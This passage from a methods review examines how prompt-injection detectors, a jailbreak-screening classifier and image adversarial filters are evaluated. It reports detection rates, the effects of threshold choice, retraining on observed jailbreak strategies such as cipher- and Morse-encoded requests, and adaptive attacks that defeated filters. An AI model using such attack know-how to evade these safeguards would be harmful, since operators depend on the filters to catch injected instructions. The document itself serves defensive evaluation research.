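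The table shows seven of the detectors, with false-positive rates at the default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same benchmark.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo (%) | False positives, τ-bench (%) | Detected, AgentDojo (%) | Detected, τ-bench (%) | Detected, BIPIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
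| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard has the best detection rate on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of detectors comes in the same order on both benchmarks, 0 if half the pairs do and −1 if none do. For detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Even at 0.28, only about 64% of pairs kept their order, and with fifteen detectors a tau of that size could be due to chance.

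False-positive rankings on the two agent benchmarks agreed much better, with a tau of 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. A team can therefore use one agent benchmark to predict which detectors are likely to raise too many alarms on another, but not to predict their false-positive rates. Prismor flagged seven times as many benign outputs on τ-bench as on AgentDojo, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged about a seventh as many. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on one benchmark could be badly wrong on the other.

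Benign prose is an even worse guide to how often a filter will raise false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, another of the fifteen, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. False alarms also add up over a task. AgentDojo's tasks involve about 3.5 tool outputs each, and ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of them. At a rate of 1% per output, independent false alarms would interrupt about 3.5% of tasks, so it makes sense to set the false-alarm target per task.

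### What the training data explain

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks. The data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. Liu's 95.1% comes from the test half alone, and using both halves raises it only to 97.9%. Holding out the exact attacks made little difference, because the attacks in both halves have the same style and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document.

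For τ-bench, Liu took the attacks from another collection, InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters, not the wording of the attacks. With only nine unseen attacks, the comparison can rule out a large benefit from training on the same wording, but not a modest one.

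Horizon-Labs, which has the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, fits this explanation. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu's search of its training sources found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. However, Prompt Guard 2 has no documented training on agent data, and its larger version still caught 69.4% and 57.9% of the attacks on them. Input form is probably a large part of the explanation, but Liu could audit only two detectors, and the search would have missed paraphrases.

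Prompt Guard 1's measured detection rate depends heavily on the test text, even at the same target false-positive rate. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the filter, which Meta also developed, detected 71.4% of indirect injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu measured between 2.9% and 36.0% at that rate, depending on the benchmark.

### What the threshold explains

Training and threshold choice both contribute to the contrast between PIGuard's 95.1% and 2.1%, and Liu's detailed results make it possible to separate them.

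| Detector and benchmark | AUROC (%) | False positives at default threshold (%) | Detected at default threshold (%) | Detected at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, BIPIA | 99 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 95.1 |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 83 | 20.0 | 73.1 | 2.1 |
| ProtectAI v2, BIPIA | 32 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 82 | 20.0 | 58.6 | 0.5 |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard's detection rate falls from 73.1% to 2.1% when the threshold changes, even though its scores stay the same. A paper that reported results only at the default threshold would make PIGuard look useful, though at that threshold it would interrupt many harmless tasks.

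Training explains why changing the threshold does so much damage on AgentDojo and none on BIPIA. PIGuard scores almost all of BIPIA's injected inputs higher than the benign ones, so many thresholds work. On AgentDojo, the scores overlap so much that no threshold separates the two groups, and some harmless outputs, including the message "Password updated.", get the highest possible score. ProtectAI v2 has an AUROC of 32% on BIPIA, which means that it usually gives injected inputs lower scores than benign ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

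Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, changed only a probe's training data, adding harmless conversations that closely matched the attacked ones. At the default threshold, this cut the false-alarm rate on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. When they set the threshold on normal traffic instead, the median detection rate was 95% with the added data and 91% without. Much of the large difference at the default threshold therefore came from calibration. In applications that the probe hadn't seen in training, detection still depended on how they set the threshold.

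The way a developer presents text to the detector is also a setting, and which option looks better can depend on the measure used. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each input. Labelling AgentDojo's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut false positives at the default threshold from 28.6% to 10.6%, but it also lowered detection at a fixed 1% false-positive rate from 30.3% to 20.1%.

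Liu acknowledges choosing each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. On AgentDojo, Liu ran three attack templates through the same 339 tool calls, and the published counts imply that the 585 benign outputs are 195 outputs repeated three times. At 1%, a detector can flag only one or two distinct benign outputs, so a single unusual output can move the threshold a lot. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as detectors. One caught 55.3% of the injections, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, and Liu attributes the wide interval to a few high-scoring benign outputs.

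The 195 outputs also exclude the clean versions of the 144 outputs that an attacker could write to. PIGuard's default threshold flags 20.0% of the 195 and 29.5% of all 339, which implies about 42% of the missing 144. A deployed agent would see those outputs too, so the threshold for a true 1% false-positive rate would probably be higher, and detection lower. PIGuard's poor result isn't due to one odd message, since its default threshold flags 39 of the 195. But small differences between detectors on AgentDojo shouldn't be given much weight. All the attacks were static, so Liu treats every detection rate as an upper bound.

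### Tuning on a few observed jailbreaks

Some developers deliberately tune on attacks because they think known attacks are worth blocking quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with six jailbreaking strategies. They gave the defender as few as one successful example of each, had a language model write about a thousand similar prompts per strategy, and used these prompts to retrain Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens prompts.

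They then tested the retrained classifier on new harmful requests, using both the same strategies and variants that the defender had not seen. For example, for a strategy that hides requests in code, the defender had seen a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers, and the variant used Morse code. Retraining cut the attacks' average success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. Both reductions are large, but the share of the initial success rate that remained was about 16 times higher on the variants (6.4% compared with 0.4%).

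Another method had a language model write text patterns that matched the examples. Given one example per strategy, it cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect than retraining did when tested on the variants. A developer who tested only on the original strategies would have thought the two methods were closer in effectiveness than they are.

These variants are a harder test than new examples of the same attack but an easier test than a held-out family, because each variant shares its strategy with an attack the defender saw. The 93.6% therefore doesn't measure performance against a seventh strategy, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew the method might find ways around it.

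After retraining, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold on the training set so that the system would refuse the same share of inputs as before. A classifier usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set this way can produce more false alarms in use. Refusals of new benign prompts did rise slightly. The benign prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Peng and colleagues accept that part of the good result came from fitting the classifier to that source. An operator using this method on email or tool outputs would have to reset the threshold on benign text from its own system that was not used in retraining.

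## Reporting the choice and checking a published claim

Only the developer knows whether a robust accuracy of 62% came from one planned test or was the best of forty tries, so a reader depends on the paper's account of how the setting was chosen.

### What a developer should report

1. **Every candidate.** This includes settings and whole filters that the developer dropped early. Without the full list, nobody can estimate the selection bias. Das and colleagues do this fairly well in the SHIELD paper, which mentions that they tried larger median windows, such as 7×7, and ruled them out because accuracy was extremely poor.
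2. **The selection rule.** It should be precise enough for someone else to reach the same setting from the same scores, so it needs the clean-accuracy budget and the way of breaking ties.
3. **The tuning data.** The developer should name the images and attacks, give each attack's strength and number of iterations, and say whether it took the filter into account.
4. **The moment of freezing.** If anything changed after the first test score, the paper should say what.
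5. **The full table of settings and attacks, with clean accuracy.** Readers can then apply a different rule if they disagree with the developer's.
6. **Intervals.** For a score p on n images, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At 60%, that is 9.6 points either way on 100 images and 3.0 on 1,000. The interval doesn't include the bias from picking the best of several settings.
7. **The result under a clean-data rule.** Putting it beside the attack-tuned result shows how much the developer gained by tuning on attacks.

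A report on a filter for language-model inputs also needs to give the exact version of every model involved and the wording of any prompt. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) used the same 16 kinds of attack to try to make different language models reveal a secret key. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on another. If a vendor updates the model behind a filter, the defence can change even though the developer has kept the threshold fixed.

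All this fits in a paragraph and a table. The paragraph below is a specimen, and every figure in it is invented.

> *This example is invented.* The developers compared six JPEG qualities (90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15) and tried no other filter. On 2,000 tuning images, they ran PGD at 4/255 and CW L2, both static. They had written down their selection rule beforehand. Among the qualities that lost at most 2 points of clean accuracy, they would choose the one with the highest worst-case score across the two attacks. The rule selected quality 45, which they froze on 3 March, before running any attack on the 2,000 test images. On those images, clean accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.5% without the filter. Robust accuracy was 62% under PGD (95% interval 60 to 64), 71% under CW L2 (69 to 73) and 34% under JSMA (32 to 36), which they had held out of tuning. When they recomputed PGD against quality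 45, robust accuracy was only 8% (7 to 9). A rule that used only clean data, with the same 2-point limit, would have selected quality 30, which scored 60% under static PGD, 67% under CW L2, 37% under JSMA and 9% under recomputed PGD. The accompanying table gives results for all six qualities under the three static attacks.

In this example, the two rules give results at most 4 points apart, while recomputing PGD lowers the score by 54 points. The 8% therefore matters more to a reader than why the developers chose 45.

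### Checking a claim

Most papers report less than this, but a reader can still learn a lot by checking five things in order.

1. **Find where the setting came from.** The answer is usually in the experimental setup or an appendix. If the developer chose the setting on clean data, the score isn't fitted to the attack. If the setting came from earlier work, the reader has to ask how that work chose it. If the paper doesn't say, the reader can't conclude anything either way.
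2. **See whether the setting changes between attacks or datasets.** If it changes between attacks, the scores come from per-attack tuning, and no filter that an operator could deploy achieves them all. A change between datasets is less serious, because operators usually know what kind of images they will receive.
3. **See whether the tuning and test images are the same.** If they are, the score is probably a little too high, and the selection-bias formula gives a rough limit on the error.
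4. **Recompute the result under one fixed setting**, as with the feature squeezing tables. If the paper gives only the best score for each attack, those scores are upper bounds on what any one setting achieves.
5. **Look for an attack on the frozen setting**, first in the paper and then in later work. Without one, the score applies only to attackers who don't know about the filter.

An adaptive attack in the original paper is a good sign, but the attack may be weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. The developers of each had argued that it withstood attackers with full knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that the original papers had set.

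Athalye and colleagues list signs of a faulty attack that a reader can often spot in a results table. A single-step attack may do more damage than an iterative one, or an attack with no access to the model's gradient may beat one with full access. The success rate may barely rise when the attacker is allowed to make much larger changes. An attack is also suspect if it sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes.

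The first four checks are about how far to trust the reported number, and a defence whose number is inflated by leakage may still be a good one. When Rice and colleagues chose a model on the test images, for example, they gained only 0.2 points. A developer can also choose a setting properly for a filter that any informed attacker can defeat.

### Guo and colleagues: one setting, no stated origin

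Guo and colleagues tested five filters on ImageNet against FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and CW L2. The filters were 3-bit rounding, JPEG at quality 75 and three less common ones. Cropping averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random 90×90 pieces of the image. Total variation minimisation drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest, with a weight of 0.03 on smoothness. Image quilting rebuilds the image from 5×5 patches of clean photographs.

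The paper says the researchers "fixed the hyperparameters of our defenses in all experiments", but it doesn't say where the values came from. It doesn't mention other candidates, a selection rule or tuning images. Quality 75 is a common default in JPEG software, so they may have kept it. The smoothness weight of 0.03 has no such obvious explanation. They could have picked it by eye on clean images or by its score against these four attacks, and we can't tell from the paper which they did.

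The paper does better on the second check. Each filter keeps the same settings across all four attacks and all strengths, so it isn't tuned per attack. The one exception to "all experiments" is quilting, which uses the closest matching patch in the first two experiments and a random choice among the ten closest in the rest. The paper gives no reason for the change. Because the setting changes only between experiments, all four attacks in any one comparison are still tested against the same filter.

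It is impossible to tell whether the tuning and test images are the same without knowing whether any images were used for tuning. The quilting patches, at least, come from ImageNet's training set.

There is no table of settings to recompute, but the filter itself also has to be chosen. The next table gives robust accuracy in percent for networks that Guo and colleagues retrained on filtered images. The attacker has the retrained network but doesn't know about the filter.

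| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Best filter for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 49.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 43.9 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 44.9 |
| CW L2 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 48.4 |
| Average | 44.8 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 46.7 |
| Lowest | 41.1 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Clean accuracy | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | |

Picking the best filter for each attack raises the average by less than 2 points over cropping alone, so quoting the best scores wouldn't be far off. The ranking depends more on what the attacker knows. Quilting has the lowest average here, yet it did particularly well when the attacker had only the original network, withstanding 80–90% of attacks. According to the abstract, the best defence eliminates 60% of attacks in the first situation and 90% in the second, but the two figures may describe different filters.

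FGSM also does more damage than iterative FGSM under total variation minimisation. This would suggest a fault if the attacks were adaptive. But they are static, so it is more likely that the iterative attack fits its changes closely to the unfiltered network, which makes them easier for the filter to disrupt.

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to be hard to attack, because both are random and difficult to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues recomputed the attack with the filter included, using BPDA to approximate the missing gradient and averaging over the randomness, and accuracy fell to 0%. The origin of the 0.03 is still unknown, but the defence fails against an attacker who knows about it, regardless of how that value was chosen.

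### SHIELD: a sweep on the test images

SHIELD splits an image into 8×8 blocks and compresses each at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of a classifier, each retrained on images compressed at one of those qualities, then vote on the answer. Das and colleagues compare this with plain JPEG at nine qualities, median smoothing with two window sizes and total variation denoising at four weights.

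The SHIELD paper explains that its four JPEG qualities are spread evenly over the scale because attackers can vary the strength of their changes. SHIELD's developers also tried larger ensembles, with 8 and 64 votes, which scored between 0.3 and 1.4 points higher under FGSM at every strength. They kept the smaller ensemble because it was faster, so they didn't choose its size to get the highest score. However, an earlier version that they entered in a competition used qualities 90, 80 and 70, and the paper doesn't say whether they compared other sets.

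The sweeps and the final results both use the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, so the paper fails the third check. This hardly matters with so many images, because the selection-bias formula gives a bias of at most about 0.3 points for nine settings with a robust accuracy near 60%.

The published table contains all the data needed for the fourth check. Selected rows follow, in percent, with FGSM and iterative FGSM at a strength of 4.

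| Filter | Clean accuracy | CW L2 | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 | 11.5 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 | 61.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83 | 74.43 | 74.36 | 55.18 | 45.12 | 62.3 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 73.61 | 73.11 | 73.17 | 59.53 | 47.96 | 63.4 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.48 | 71.03 | 71.05 | 62.14 | 51.81 | 64.0 |
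| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.08 | 69.63 | 69.67 | 62.52 | 53.51 | 63.8 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 | 63.2 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 | 67.2 |

The best JPEG quality is 90 against CW L2, 100 against DeepFool, 30 against iterative FGSM and 20 against FGSM. Tuning the quality for each attack gives an average of (74.43 + 74.41 + 62.52 + 55.81)/4 = 66.8%, which is 2.8 points above the 64.0% average for the best single quality, 40. The lowest score is 55.81% whether the quality is tuned for each attack or one quality is chosen to maximise the lowest score, because FGSM is the hardest attack at every quality and quality 20 is the best against it.

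Choosing the quality setting on clean data does nearly as well as tuning it on the attacks. Quality 100, which has the highest clean accuracy, averages 61.3% accuracy under attack. Allowing a 2-point loss in clean accuracy leads to quality 70, which averages 63.4%, 0.6 points below the best single quality.

SHIELD averages 67.2%, 3.2 points above the best single JPEG quality but only 0.4 above JPEG tuned for each attack. Per-attack tuning would therefore make JPEG look better in this table, though SHIELD, with one fixed setting, still scores slightly higher. In a test on another classifier, ResNet-v2 101, Das and colleagues do report JPEG at its best quality for each attack, and they print that quality beside each score: 100 for CW L2 and DeepFool, 70 for iterative FGSM and 40 for FGSM.

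Some of SHIELD's 3.2-point lead may come from its classifiers rather than its compression. The attacker computed the images on the original classifier, which plain JPEG also uses, whereas SHIELD votes with retrained copies that the attacker never saw.

The abstract needs more care than the table. It announces that the approaches eliminate up to 98% of attacks when the attacker has the original classifier. The figure is the share of lost accuracy that the filter recovers, and it matches plain JPEG at quality 100 against DeepFool:

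(74.41 − 9.78) / (75.59 − 9.78) = 98%.

Against FGSM, the same setting recovers (44.00 − 18.40)/(75.59 − 18.40) = 45%. SHIELD recovers 94% under DeepFool and 71% under FGSM. An "up to" figure is the result for the attack the filter handles best, so quoting it is a mild form of selection even when the setting stays fixed.

All of these attacks are static. Several of SHIELD's developers later helped to attack it with full knowledge of the defence in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). The attack ran PGD through a differentiable approximation of JPEG and averaged over the four qualities and four classifiers. SHIELD classified 17 of 1,000 images correctly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 intensity levels, twice the maximum in the original paper, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the attack's greater strength.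 Running the same attack with a limit of 4 or 8 levels would show how much.

Cornelius and colleagues report a different figure in their abstract, a 64.3% success rate for an attack targeted at the least likely class. Because the attack was targeted, subtracting that rate from 100% would give a misleading robust accuracy of 35.7% for SHIELD, when the true figure was 1.7%.

A reader can establish that reusing the images barely affected SHIELD's scores and that the choice of JPEG quality changed the average by a few points. The original paper can't show how well SHIELD works against an attacker who knows about it, and the later paper suggests that it works badly.

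### How often papers leave the choice unclear

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for the ten pitfalls they describe. They call a parameter selection biased if the final parameters "indirectly depend on the test set", for example because the developers set a detection threshold using test data. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third joined them to settle disputes.

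Their chart shows biased selection as present in 3 of 30 papers (10%), partly present in 2 and absent from 9. The reviewers couldn't tell for the other 16, and Arp and colleagues attribute such cases to papers that don't describe their parameters or how they tuned them. Depending on those 16 papers, the share with at least some biased selection could be anywhere from 17% (5 of 30) to 70% (21 of 30). Among the 14 papers that the reviewers could judge, it was 36% (5 of 14).

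These figures apply only indirectly to filters. The 30 papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, and Arp and colleagues excluded research on the security of machine learning itself, which includes most filter papers. Developers in both fields tune thresholds and parameters in similar ways, so the problem is probably common among filters too, but the 10% figure is not an estimate of its rate there. In a survey of the researchers who wrote these papers, 62% agreed that this pitfall is easy to avoid.

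Evertz and colleagues similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They found data leakage present in 15, partly present in 5 and likely in another 27, a total of 47 papers (65%). (A later passage in their paper gives 57%, which doesn't match these counts.) "Likely" typically means the test data were public before the model's training ended, so the model may have learned from them. Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

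When someone tunes a filter on test data, the data influence their choice among a few settings. In the papers that Evertz and colleagues flagged, test data may instead have influenced the model's parameters, often during training by a vendor who doesn't disclose the training data. Freezing the settings and splitting the test set don't prevent this leakage. The best remedy is test data created after the model was trained.

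The size of the error can differ too. Choosing one of eight settings can pass at most three bits from the test data into the defence, whereas a language model can memorise whole examples. Evertz and colleagues trained a code model to find security flaws, then added a fifth of the test data to its training set. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets and kept rising almost in proportion as they added more.

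A "likely" leak isn't a proven one, though. They also gave seven language models, four of them commercial, the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of those datasets, and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. A model can learn from text that it can't reproduce, so this doesn't rule out leakage, but it is a reason not to assume that the results in all 47 papers are inflated.
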